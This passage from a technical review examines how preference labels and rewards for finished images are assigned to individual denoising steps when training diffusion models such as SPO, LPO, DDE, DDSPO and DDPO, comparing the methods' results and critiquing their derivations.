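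where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score at the predicted image and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the possible finished images. A score that is linear in the image has no gap. Otherwise, the gap tends to be largest early in the chain, when the possible images differ most.

A gap that is the same for both candidates doesn't affect their order. But if the reward model gives blurry pictures low scores, it will score the candidate whose outcome is more settled higher, because that candidate's predicted image is sharper, even if the other candidate would lead to better pictures.

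Ren and colleagues cite a theorem from work on reconstructing images from noisy measurements, which says that the gap can approach zero as the measurement noise increases. The theorem can't be right in the form they give. If the two cat pictures are the points −1 and 1 on a line and the score is $4+2x^2$, the average score is 6 and the score of the average is 4, so the gap is 2. Adding random noise with mean zero to the score doesn't change the average gap, but for noise with a standard deviation of 10, their formula limits the gap to at most about 0.016. A reward model doesn't add such noise anyway.

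Their comparison with the average score of 100 finished images per latent is more useful. Besides the aesthetic score, it covers compressibility, which measures how small a file the image makes as a JPEG. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value, before training and after training on 10,000 and 40,000 samples:

| Steps left | Aesthetic, before | 10,000 | 40,000 | Compressibility, before | 10,000 | 40,000 |
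|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.5% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 24.9% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 3.8% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Ren and colleagues do not report the error for the first two of TailorPO's five training steps, $t=20$ and 16, where the predicted image is blurriest. For the original model, the aesthetic error is more than ten times as large with 12 steps left as with one, so it is probably even larger at those two steps.

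Ren and colleagues conclude that the ranking is reliable because DPO needs only the order of the candidates, which a small error doesn't change. That depends on how much the candidates differ. Suppose the finished images for a prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 aesthetic points and all 20 steps contribute equally. Two candidates from one latent then differ in value by about 0.13 points on average, while the average error with 12 steps left is about 0.3 points. If the errors are normally distributed and independent for the two candidates, the ranking is right only 59% of the time, or 73% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

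The two candidates' errors are probably highly correlated, because the candidates are so similar. The compressibility errors also suggest this. With 12 steps left, they varied by only about five percentage points around their average of 22.6%. Much of this error may be a shift in the same direction for every latent, because blurry pictures make small files. Such a shift would largely cancel when two candidates are compared. But Ren and colleagues measured single latents, not pairs, so the accuracy of the ranking is unknown.

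The results also depend on the reward model. With PickScore as the training target, TailorPO raised the PickScore from 20.20 to only 20.34, while D3PO reached 20.40 with whole-image labels. This and the poor result of plain PickScore in SPO suggest that PickScore works poorly on unfinished images.

### LPO: the diffusion model as judge

A diffusion model already takes noisy latents, the timestep and the prompt as input. Latent Preference Optimization (LPO), the method of *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, therefore builds its judge from the diffusion model's own parts. The latent and the prompt go through the U-Net, the network that normally predicts the noise. The judge takes the activations from the U-Net's downsampling and middle blocks, averages them over the image and projects them to a vector $V$. The text encoder's summary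 of the prompt gives a second vector $T$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a learned factor $\tau$:

$$S(c,x_t)=\tau\,\frac{V\cdot T}{\lVert V\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}$$

The judge gives the prompt more weight by computing the middle-block activations a second time with an empty prompt and amplifying the difference between the two results. It doesn't need a predicted clean image or the decoder.

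The judge is trained on Pick-a-Pic v1 with the same kind of loss as SPO's, and each noisy pair again keeps the label of the clean pair. The LPO paper acknowledges that this labelling fails when the winner is better in one respect and worse in another. It therefore keeps only pairs in which the winner matches the prompt at least as well as the loser, by both CLIP Score and VQAScore, and has an aesthetic score no more than 0.5 below the loser's. About a third of the pairs with a winner pass this filter.

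The paper tested how the filter affects the generator that LPO trains. GenEval, one of its measures, checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions:

| Pairs used to train the judge | Number of pairs | LAION aesthetic | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 5.47 | 42.56 | 20.56 |
| No filter | over 500,000 | 5.77 | 45.66 | 21.49 |
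| Winner's aesthetic score no lower | 101,573 | 6.39 | 45.77 | 21.61 |
| At most 0.5 lower | 168,539 | 5.95 | 48.39 | 21.69 |
| At most 1 lower | 201,885 | 5.75 | 48.62 | 21.47 |

Without any filter, the generator achieved 82% of the best PickScore gain and about half of the best GenEval gain, so inconsistent labels do limited harm when they only train a judge. The strictest filter gave the highest aesthetic score but hardly improved GenEval over no filter. It should have given the best results throughout if the main benefit of filtering were labels that survive the noise. The filter seems mostly to affect which qualities the judge learns to score highly.

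Like SPO, LPO trains the generator on the best and worst of four candidates from a shared latent. It converts their scores into probabilities that add up to one, and discards the pair if the probabilities are too close. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the required difference rises with $\sigma_t$ from 0.35 to 0.5, so the better candidate needs a probability of at least 67.5% at the smallest $\sigma_t$ and 75% at the largest. The lower threshold at small $\sigma_t$ keeps more pairs from late steps, where the candidates are very similar.

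Varying the threshold raised the generator's PickScore only slightly, from 21.57 with a constant threshold of 0.5 to 21.69. This gain of 0.12 is smaller than the 0.16 difference between SPO's two equivalent runs.

LPO's judge takes 15 GPU-hours to train for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 52 for SDXL, about half as long as SPO's. Training both the judge and the generator takes 23 and 92 GPU-hours with LPO, compared with 80 and 234 with SPO.

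However, the judge works only with latents from the image encoder it was built for. A judge built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses the same encoder, from 48.59 to 56.01. When LPO applied the same judge to SDXL, which uses a different encoder, the score fell from 49.40 to 40.85.

Other researchers have adopted LPO's judge. *Flash-DMD* (2025), a paper on generating images in a few steps, uses it because other reward models ignore the timestep and need the decoder at every step they score. These design advantages don't show how accurate the judge is.

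The LPO paper measures how often the judge scores the image people preferred above the other in held-out Pick-a-Pic pairs. The version built from Stable Diffusion 1.5 was right for 65.5% of clean pairs and 67.2% of pairs with light noise (timestep 200 of 1,000). The SDXL version was right for 67.4% of clean pairs and 69.3% of lightly noised ones, while PickScore reached 71.9% on clean pairs. The paper gives no such figure for heavy noise, although LPO uses the judge up to timestep 950.

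### How much can a judge see through heavy noise?

Two papers from 2026 help to fill this gap. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, built a judge called DiNa-LRM from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and trained it on about 800,000 pairs. They also keep the clean pair's label, but they assume that it becomes less certain as the noise increases. If $\sigma(t)$ is the share of noise in the latent, from 0 to 1, the probability that the first image wins is

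$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{r(x_t^w)-r(x_t^l)}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma(t)^2+0.01)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score difference of 1 makes the win practically certain for clean images, but gives a probability of only 89% when $\sigma(t)=0.4$ and 73% when it is 0.8. A wrong label on a very noisy pair therefore has less influence on the judge.

In tests on four collections of human preferences, this raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.5%. When the judge combined three noise levels, the gain was larger, from 70.4% to 72.5%. Accuracy was higher at medium noise, between 0.3 and 0.7, than on clean or very noisy images. The LPO paper also found that a little noise helped, and suggests that noise activates the features a diffusion model learned in its original training, which was on noisy images.

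In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested judges under heavier noise. Their own judge adds 32 trainable vectors, called registers, to a Stable Diffusion 3 model that otherwise stays fixed. The registers collect information from the model's layers, and a small network turns it into a score. The judge's training labels come from reward models that ranked the finished images.

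They compared the judges on 54,170 pairs at a noise level of 0.8, where a latent is one part image to four parts noise. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reaches that ratio at about timestep 750 of 1,000. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Judge | Images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LPO's judge, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Noisy | 56.4% |
| LPO's judge, SDXL | Noisy | 58.0% |
| DiNa-LRM | Noisy | 66.5% |
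| Reward registers | Noisy | 68.3% |
| ImageReward | Clean | 65.3% |
| PickScore | Clean | 69.5% |
| HPSv3 | Clean | 74.8% |

From images that were four fifths noise, the registers predicted human choices better than ImageReward did from the clean images. The newer judges use newer diffusion models, so their better results don't come only from their designs.

A judge that ranked every latent correctly by value would still score well below 100% on a test that takes its answers from the finished images, because later steps also affect which image wins. In the model with 20 equal steps, the latent with the higher value after five steps leads to the better image only 67% of the time.

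These pairs are also easier to judge than those in SPO and LPO. Each pair consists of two separate images, with noise added afterwards, that may differ in layout, style or the model that made them. SPO and LPO compare candidates from one latent, which differ very little. An accuracy of 68% on separate images is therefore weak evidence of how often a judge would rank those candidates correctly.

Labelling an intermediate latent by one finished result is common outside these papers too. *LatSearch* (2026), on video generation, credits an intermediate latent with the finished video's score according to the latent's similarity to the end result. Similarity indicates how much of the video is already settled, but a settled latent can still lead to a bad video. As in D3PO, the score comes from one of the many results that could have followed from that latent.

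### Finishing several images from each candidate

The most direct way to estimate the value of a latent is to finish several images from it and average their scores. This works with any score, including file size. People could also do the scoring, because they would see only finished images.

The difficulty is the amount of computation, and the earlier figures for ten remaining steps are one case of a general formula. With $k$ equal steps left and $n$ finished images from each of two candidates, the candidate with the higher average is really the better one with probability

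$$P(\text{label correct})=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k/n}}$$

Being right 75% of the time requires $n = k$, or as many images per candidate as there are steps left. Each image takes $k$ passes through the network, so the pair takes $2k^2$. Labelling all 20 steps of a chain takes $2(19^2+18^2+\dots+1^2)=4{,}940$ passes, over 100 times as many as a pair of D3PO chains takes. Being right 90% of the time requires about 9.5 times as many images, or about 47,000 passes. The averages also go out of date during training, because they depend on the model that finishes the images.

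The method is more practical for checking judges that need less computation. A researcher could take 100 pairs of candidates with 12 steps left, finish 100 images from each candidate, and count how often a judge agrees with the averages. This would take 240,000 passes, as many as generating 12,000 ordinary images in 20 steps. In the model with equal steps, the averages would rank a pair correctly 89% of the time, which is enough to distinguish a good judge from guessing.

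### Which steps can be judged?

The two methods with trained judges disagree about the noisiest steps. Stable Diffusion's full noise scale has 1,000 timesteps, and a 20-step chain uses every fiftieth. SPO trains only up to timestep 750, which leaves out roughly the first five steps, while LPO trains on the whole chain. Both papers tested several ranges on Stable Diffusion 1.5. LPO's ranges end 50 timesteps earlier than SPO's, but otherwise correspond:

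| Timesteps used | SPO: PickScore | SPO: aesthetic | LPO: PickScore | LPO: aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.53 | 5.37 | 20.56 | 5.47 |
| 0–250 | 20.61 | 5.41 | 20.46 | 5.43 |
| 250–500 | 20.60 | 5.34 | 20.76 | 5.53 |
| 500–750 | 20.43 | 5.58 | 20.95 | 5.74 |
| 750–1,000 | – | – | 21.54 | 5.85 |
| 0–750 | 21.43 | 5.89 | 21.02 | 5.77 |
| 0–1,000 | 19.77 | 5.11 | 21.69 | 5.95 |

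When SPO training included the noisiest quarter of the denoising steps, the model scored worse on all four of Liang and colleagues' measures than it had before training. With LPO, training on that quarter alone produced between 81% and 98% of the gain from training on the whole chain, depending on the measure.

The LPO paper attributes the contrast to the judges. SPO's judge scores a predicted clean image, which is extremely blurred at the start of the chain, while LPO's judge scores the latent directly. But in the test by Feng and colleagues, LPO's judge was right only 56% to 58% of the time under heavy noise. Its accuracy varied between collections, from 52% to 66%. It may do better within LPO, where the prompts come from the collection it was trained on and the latents from the model it was built from. Even so, a better judge may not fully explain the contrast.

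The threshold could be just as important. Up to timestep 750, SPO trains on the best and worst of its four candidates, however close their scores are. Extending this rule to the noisiest steps adds many pairs with nearly equal scores. LPO's threshold discards such pairs, and a judge that is barely better than guessing overall can be right much more often when its two scores are far apart. The lowest constant threshold in the LPO paper was 0.3, which still requires a probability of at least 65% for the better candidate, so none of its runs tests the judge without this selection.

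The noisiest steps also have larger consequences, because the candidates differ most there and much of the layout is still undecided. Labels at these steps can therefore improve the picture considerably if they are good, or damage it if they are consistently wrong. This may be why the same steps helped one method so much and harmed the other.

The settings for $\beta$ also differ, at 10 for SPO and 500 for LPO, but this is unlikely to be the reason, since LPO still reached a PickScore of 21.53 with $\beta=20$.

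LPO's results probably understate how much later steps can contribute. Fewer pairs pass its threshold at low noise, so the runs restricted to those steps had less training data, as the LPO paper notes. SPO has no such threshold and gained 0.90 in PickScore from timesteps up to 750, while LPO gained 0.46 from about the same range. Training SPO on the noisiest quarter with LPO's judge, once with the threshold and once without, would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of discarding uncertain pairs.

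## Can the whole-image label be kept and used more carefully?

SPO, TailorPO and LPO all depend on judging unfinished images. Other methods keep the preference for the finished image but change how training uses it. Most of them adjust how much weight that preference gets at each step. This can help if some steps have more reliable labels than others, but it can't correct a wrong label. DDSPO avoids wrong whole-image labels, but only by replacing the human preference with a comparison between the model's own predictions for a good prompt and a worse one.

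### Discounting later steps

Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, give the early steps more weight. They argue that people first check whether an image has the right shapes and matches the prompt, which depends on the early steps, and look at the details afterwards. They suppose that each step has a hidden reward $r_t$ and that the judge compares chains by a discounted total:

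$$e=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-t}\,r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The first step, at $t=T$, has full weight, and each later step has $\gamma$ times the weight of the one before it.

They then apply the DPO derivation to single steps, with $C$ in place of $\beta$, so that $r_t=C\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+C\log Z(x_t)$. Putting this into the totals for the two chains gives

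$$e^w-e^l=C\sum_t\gamma^{\,T-t}\Delta_t+C\sum_t\gamma^{\,T-t}\big[\log Z(x_t^w)-\log Z(x_t^l)\big]$$

They then drop the second sum and normalise the weights:

$$\mathcal L_\gamma=-\log\rho\Big(C\sum_t w_t\,\Delta_t\Big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\gamma^{\,T-t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-s}}$$

D3PO's derivation omits a similar factor without comment, whereas Yang, Chen and Zhou give a reason for omitting theirs. Adding the same bonus to every reward at a latent doesn't change which step the best model takes from there. They can therefore choose bonuses that make the second sum positive or zero, so that dropping it gives a lower bound on the probability of the observed preference. But the bonuses also change the chains' total rewards, and therefore the probability that the judge prefers one chain. The bound holds for a judge whose scores include the bonuses, but may not hold for the original judge.

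The effect of the discount is easiest to see in the direction of the update:

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_\gamma=C\Big(1-\rho\big(C\textstyle\sum_s w_s\Delta_s\big)\Big)\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\log p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)-\log p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)\Big]$$

Everything in front of the square bracket is positive, so training still pushes every step of the preferred chain up and every step of the other chain down. (The paper's own version multiplies each step's gradient by that step's probability under the original model, and concludes that improbable steps change less. The loss doesn't imply this factor.)

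The earlier pair of invented three-step chains shows the consequence:

| | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's contribution minus loser's | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Weight with $\gamma=1$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weight with $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Weight with $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The middle step has the wrong label in every row. Only a negative weight would correct it, and no discount produces one. Other schedules don't either. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that a weight depending only on the timestep rescales the preference term in Diffusion-DPO without changing its sign. *ColorFLUX* (2026), on colouring old photographs, multiplies $\beta$ by $(1-t)^2$, which can't be negative.

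A discount can still reduce the harm from wrong labels if it gives more weight to steps whose labels are more often right. Suppose two steps make normally distributed contributions to the final score, with the early step accounting for four fifths of the variance and the late step for the rest. The label is then right 85% of the time for the early step and 65% for the late one, so it makes sense to favour the early step. If 20 steps contribute equally, the label is right 57% of the time for every step, and a discount only concentrates the training on fewer steps.

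The discounted total is also an odd model of the judge. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the 50 steps that Yang, Chen and Zhou used, a reward at the first step counts about 175 times as much as the same reward at the last. But two steps that each raise the finished image's expected score by 0.1 are equally valuable, so the hidden rewards in this derivation can't be the steps' contributions to the final score.

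### Does it help to favour the early steps?

In their main experiment, Yang, Chen and Zhou trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100,000 freshly sampled chains, in ten rounds of 10,000, using HPSv2 to choose the preferred images. They then generated one image for each of 3,200 new prompts. The HPSv2 score (multiplied by 100) rose from 27.12 to 29.04 without a discount and to 30.09 with $\gamma=0.9$. The aesthetic score, which was not used in training, rose from 5.62 to 5.94 without the discount and to 6.31 with it. People preferred the discounted model's images to the undiscounted model's in 65.1% of comparisons.

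With $\gamma=0.9$, the first ten of the 50 steps have 65% of the total weight and the last 25 have only 7%. A milder discount, $\gamma=0.99$, also made training faster and more stable than no discount.

The loss above applies one log-sigmoid to a sum over the whole chain, but the main experiment estimated that sum from a single randomly drawn step. Each update therefore applied the log-sigmoid to one step, as D3PO does, and the discount made early steps more likely to be drawn. The experiment is a fair test of drawing early steps more often, but not of a whole-chain loss.

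Kang and colleagues tried the same sampling with Diffusion-DPO and got a different result. They counted how often the trained model's image scored higher than the original model's, averaged over five automatic judges:

| Early steps drawn more often | Reference model updated | Stronger signal at noisy steps | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 69.4% |
| Yes | No | No | 67.8% |
| No | Yes | No | 76.8% |
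| Yes | Yes | No | 77.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 78.8% |

Sampling early steps more often improved the aesthetic win rate by itself but lowered the other four. Updating the reference model during training, while limiting how far it could move from the original, helped much more. The last row adds a factor inside the log-sigmoid that is larger at noisier steps, where the two models' prediction errors differ little.

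The two experiments differ in their data. Yang, Chen and Zhou used early latents from the chains that led to the compared images, while Diffusion-DPO adds noise to the finished images. The number of noise levels also matters, because using $\gamma=0.9$ over 1,000 timesteps instead of 50 steps would give 90% of the weight to the 22 noisiest timesteps, where almost nothing of either image remains.

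Another test by Kang and colleagues shows that these models learn little of the label at single steps. They took 5,000 held-out pairs and checked whether the trained model, compared with the reference, had improved more on the noised winner than on the noised loser. A published Diffusion-DPO model had done so in 48.3% of pairs, about what guessing would give, and their own version in 60.1%. Yet the Diffusion-DPO model's images beat the original model's in 67.1% of automatic comparisons. Diffusion-DPO can evidently improve images without putting the winner ahead at most noise levels, even though its loss rewards putting the winner ahead.

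### Estimating the finished image from any step

In *Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to apply the label to the finished image, which is what the judge assessed. DPO needs the probability $p_\theta(x_0)$ of that image, and computing it would take a pass through the network for every denoising step. Their method, DDE, splits the denoising chain at a random step $t$ and estimates the two parts separately, using one pass per image for each model.

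For the noisy part, from $x_T$ down to $x_t$, DDE uses stepwise estimation. It replaces each step of the model with the step that the forward process implies when the finished image is known, multiplied by a correction:

$$p_\theta(x_k\mid x_{k+1})\approx e^{r_k}\,q(x_k\mid x_{k+1},x_0)$$

The product of these $q$ terms simplifies to $q(x_t\mid x_0)$, which adds noise to the finished image. Only the sum of the corrections $r_k$ remains. DDE keeps a running average of each $r_k$ during training, separately for winners and losers and for the trained and reference models, and computes no gradient through it.

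For the part from $x_t$ to $x_0$, DDE uses single-shot estimation, a jump with the DDIM formula. The centre of the estimated distribution is the predicted clean image. With $\hat x_\theta$ and $\hat x_{\text{ref}}$ for the two models' predictions at $x_t$, let

$$g_t(x_0)=\lVert x_0-\hat x_\theta(x_t)\rVert^2-\lVert x_0-\hat x_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\rVert^2$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DDE}}=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\rho\Big(-\beta\big(g_t(x_0^w)-g_t(x_0^l)\big)+\beta R_t\Big)\Big]$$

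where $R_t$ combines the corrections for all steps before $t$. (The printed loss adds the reference error for the losing image instead of subtracting it, which must be a misprint, since DPO compares each model with its reference.)

This loss is closer to Diffusion-DPO than its derivation suggests. An error in the predicted noise becomes an error in the predicted image that is $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ times as large. Therefore

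$$g_t(x_0)=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,e_t(x_0)$$

with $e_t$ the same difference in noise-prediction errors that Diffusion-DPO uses. DDE is Diffusion-DPO with a weight for the noise level and the offset $R_t$. The weight is 0.11 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, 3 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ and 99 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$. It is always positive, so the winner's side of the comparison gets the same push at every noise level as before.

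The weight also depends on an unstated choice to treat the one-shot guess as equally uncertain at every noise level. A Gaussian log-probability divides the squared error by twice the variance, but Shi and colleagues leave this factor out. If the variance grew in proportion to $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$, the weight would cancel and only the offset would distinguish DDE from Diffusion-DPO.

### Why DDE favours the middle of the chain

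Shi and colleagues explain that DDE trains mostly on the middle steps because the log-sigmoid flattens out for large arguments, which makes the gradient small. The argument is large near the start of the chain because the weight is large, and near the end because $R_t$ has accumulated corrections from nearly all the steps.

A large weight at the start of the chain concentrates training on pairs that the model ranks against the label, and these are likely to include mislabelled ones. If $a$ is the combined strength of $\beta$ and the weight, and $m$ is the margin by which the model favours the winner, the size of the update is $a(1-\rho(am))$. Raising $a$ from 1 to 10 reduces the update from 0.27 to 0.0005 for a correctly ranked pair with $m=1$, but increases it from 0.73 to 10 for a wrongly ranked pair with $m=-1$.

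The offset brings back part of the whole-chain loss by estimating how far the model already favours winners over losers in the steps before $t$. In the layout and texture example, a whole-chain loss could stop crediting the texture once the layout explained the win. But the offset, $R_t$, is an average over the whole collection, so it is the same for every pair at a given $t$. It can weaken the late steps in general but can't pick out the pairs in which a good layout won despite a poor texture, so DDE doesn't remove the error that comes from an earlier lead.

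Shi and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 and generated eight images for each of over 300 validation prompts. These are the SDXL results, with the scores rescaled to match the other tables:

| Weighting | CLIP Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 36.64 | 28.03 | 21.54 |
| Equal for all steps | 36.99 | 28.06 | 21.91 |
| Discounted | 36.77 | 27.42 | 21.36 |
| DDE | 37.15 | 28.31 | 22.24 |

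DDE did best on all three measures. On two of them, discounting left SDXL worse than it was before training. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, 72.7% of DDE's images had a higher PickScore than the original model's, compared with 66.6% for equal weights and 59.5% for discounting. These results are further evidence that a discount doesn't transfer well from fresh chains to a fixed collection.

The case for the middle steps is weaker. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on timesteps 200 to 700 gave a CLIP Score of 33.2, against 33.1 for all timesteps and 32.0 for the original model. So half the timesteps were enough, but a difference of 0.1 doesn't show that the middle is the best half. LPO, with its own judge, got most of its gain from the noisiest quarter.

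Shi and colleagues also tried applying the preference directly to $x_t$, and the CLIP Score fell to 31.7, below the original model's. They say this happened because a preferred image doesn't imply a preferred chain. That can't be the whole explanation, because the methods with equal weights also apply the finished image's label at every step and reached 33.1.

### Choosing pairs instead of steps

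The weight can also depend on the pair, with more given to pairs whose finished images have a larger gap in score. In the layout and texture example, an image that wins by three points always has the better texture. When the textures differ and the margin is one point, the winner has the worse texture a third of the time. In the model with 20 equal steps, a step label is hardly better than chance when the finished images score almost the same, but it is right 59% of the time when the gap is one standard deviation and 68% when it is two. Unlike a discount, this weighting favours labels that are more often correct at every step.

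*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PNAPO, a method that adjusts $\beta$ according to the progress of training and the gap in HPSv2.1 score between the two images. The gap has to come from a scoring model, because a person's choice between two images doesn't show how much better the winner was.

PNAPO also changes where the latents come from. It trains rectified flow models, which learn to move from noise to image along nearly straight paths. Instead of adding unrelated noise to a finished image, PNAPO stores the noise $x_T$ from which the model generated it and interpolates:

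$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_T,\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

The network predicts the direction $x_T-x_0$. The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but uses errors in predicting this direction instead of errors in predicting the noise. Lu and colleagues report that, on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, their method gets better preference scores than Diffusion-DPO and uses much less computation. Other methods rebuild the path of a stored image by running a deterministic sampler backwards.

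These latents lie close to the path the model actually took, which removes an approximation from Diffusion-DPO. If the sampler is deterministic, every latent on a path leads to the same finished image, so the label is right that each of the winner's latents is more valuable than each of the loser's. But the value then stays the same along each path, and the whole difference between the images comes from their starting noise, so the label doesn't show which steps on the worse path should have gone differently.

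Other recent methods do not change the step labels. *DeDPO* (2026) still applies the human preference directly to the noised pair. *ToPO* (2026) assigns credit to words in the prompt instead of denoising steps. *Diffusion-SDPO* scales the loser's gradient to protect the model's accuracy on the winner, but if the winner has a merged leg, this also protects its accuracy on that leg.

### Replacing the verdict with two prompts

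*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (DDSPO) starts from the idea that a better and a worse model could supply a good and a bad example of every step. Such a pair is not normally available, so DDSPO makes one from a single frozen reference model. The better model is the reference model given the original prompt $c$, and the worse is the same model given a degraded prompt $c^-$, for example one with 40% to 70% of its tokens removed at random.

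The reference model first generates an image from each prompt. Training then adds noise to both images, as in Diffusion-DPO, but replaces the added noise as the target with the reference model's own predictions. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DDSPO}}=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\rho\big(-\beta\,(A-B)\big)\big]$$

with

$$A=\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,c)\rVert^2$$

$$B=\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,c^-)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,c)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,c^-)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,c)\rVert^2$$

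$A$ keeps the trained model close to the reference on the better image. $B$ grows as the trained model moves away from the prediction for the degraded prompt. Suppose the reference model predicts 0.6 for one coordinate with the full prompt and 0.4 with the degraded prompt. The trained model also starts at 0.6, and training pushes its prediction up, away from 0.4.

At the start of training, $A$ is zero and has no gradient, so the first update comes entirely from $B$. It moves the prediction along $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,c)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l,c^-)$. Classifier-free guidance with a negative prompt uses the same direction during sampling to exaggerate the difference between two prompts' predictions, so DDSPO builds some of that exaggeration into the network.

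Both predictions in this difference are for the same latent, so earlier steps can't favour either one. The comparison also doesn't depend on any finished image's score, so chance in later steps can't reverse it. DDSPO therefore removes both sources of error in the whole-image label, but it assumes that the full prompt gives a better step than the degraded prompt at every latent. That assumption is plausible for matching the prompt, but the comparison gives the model no information about which of two faithful pictures people would prefer.

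In the main test, every method trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same data, made from 200,000 prompts. Diffusion-DPO and a related method, DSPO, treated the image from the full prompt as the winner. A further run gave DSPO the reference model's predictions as targets. T2I-CompBench, like GenEval, tests whether images contain what the prompt describes:

| Training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Fréchet Inception Distance |
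|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.45 | 31.50 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 48.41 | 37.23 | 18.02 |
| DSPO | 48.41 | 37.93 | 18.28 |
| DSPO with step targets | 49.78 | 38.54 | 17.12 |
| DDSPO | 50.45 | 38.23 | 16.39 |

With whole-image labels, Diffusion-DPO achieved about three quarters of DDSPO's gain on GenEval, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the prompts and the rest from step targets. DDSPO's advantage on T2I-CompBench is less certain, because another table in the DDSPO paper lists its score as 37.23, the same as Diffusion-DPO's. All four methods also increased the images' measured distance from real photographs, though DDSPO increased it the least.

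The losing image matters little. One variant of DDSPO added noise to an unrelated image and used it with the degraded prompt, so it didn't need to generate a losing image. It scored 48.91 on GenEval and 38.42 on T2I-CompBench, close to the full method's scores.

The choice of degraded prompt matters more because it determines what the model learns. Random deletion gave the best GenEval score. For aesthetic quality, having a language model rewrite the prompts to make the pictures less attractive gave the highest HPSv2 score. With such prompts, DDSPO raised SDXL's HPSv2 score from 27.89 to 28.78 without human labels. Diffusion-DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic reached 28.55, and SPO, which uses a judge of noisy latents, reached 29.21.

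## How do reinforcement-learning methods divide the final reward among steps?

Reinforcement-learning methods train directly on the reward, a number that a reward model gives each image, so they don't need pairs with a winner and a loser. The reward still describes only the finished image, so these methods have to decide how much of it to credit to each denoising step. The simplest method gives every step the whole reward. This is correct on average but very noisy, and newer methods try to isolate what each step contributed.

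### Why every step can receive the final reward

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), the method of Black and colleagues, generates images with the current model, scores them and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

The formula follows because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the log-probability of a chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so every step gets the same factor. The derivation does not assume that the steps of a high-scoring image are good.

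To see what this does at a single step, let $A_t=V(x_{t-1})-V(x_t)$ be the step's contribution, with $V$ as the ordinary expected score under the model in training. The final reward is then the starting value $V(x_T)$ plus all the contributions. Now multiply this sum by the gradient for step $t$. The starting value and the contributions of earlier steps don't depend on the draw at step $t$, and the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the possible draws, so their products with it average to zero. The contributions of later steps average to zero after any draw, because $V(x_{t-1})$ already includes what the model can expect to achieve from there. Only the step's own contribution remains:

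$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;A_t\big]$$

The other steps' contributions average out over many chains, but they add noise to the gradient estimate from any single chain. Suppose that each of $T$ steps draws a standard normal number $z_t$ and adds $a z_t$ to the score $r$, and that a parameter shifts the mean of one of these draws. The correct gradient for that parameter is $a$. A single chain estimates it as $z_t(r-b)$, where $b$ is the average score. The variance of this estimate is $(T+1)a^2$, or $21a^2$ with 20 steps. Using only the step's own contribution would give the estimate $a z_t^2$, which has a variance of $2a^2$. Giving every step the same reward therefore requires about ten times as many chains to reach the same precision.

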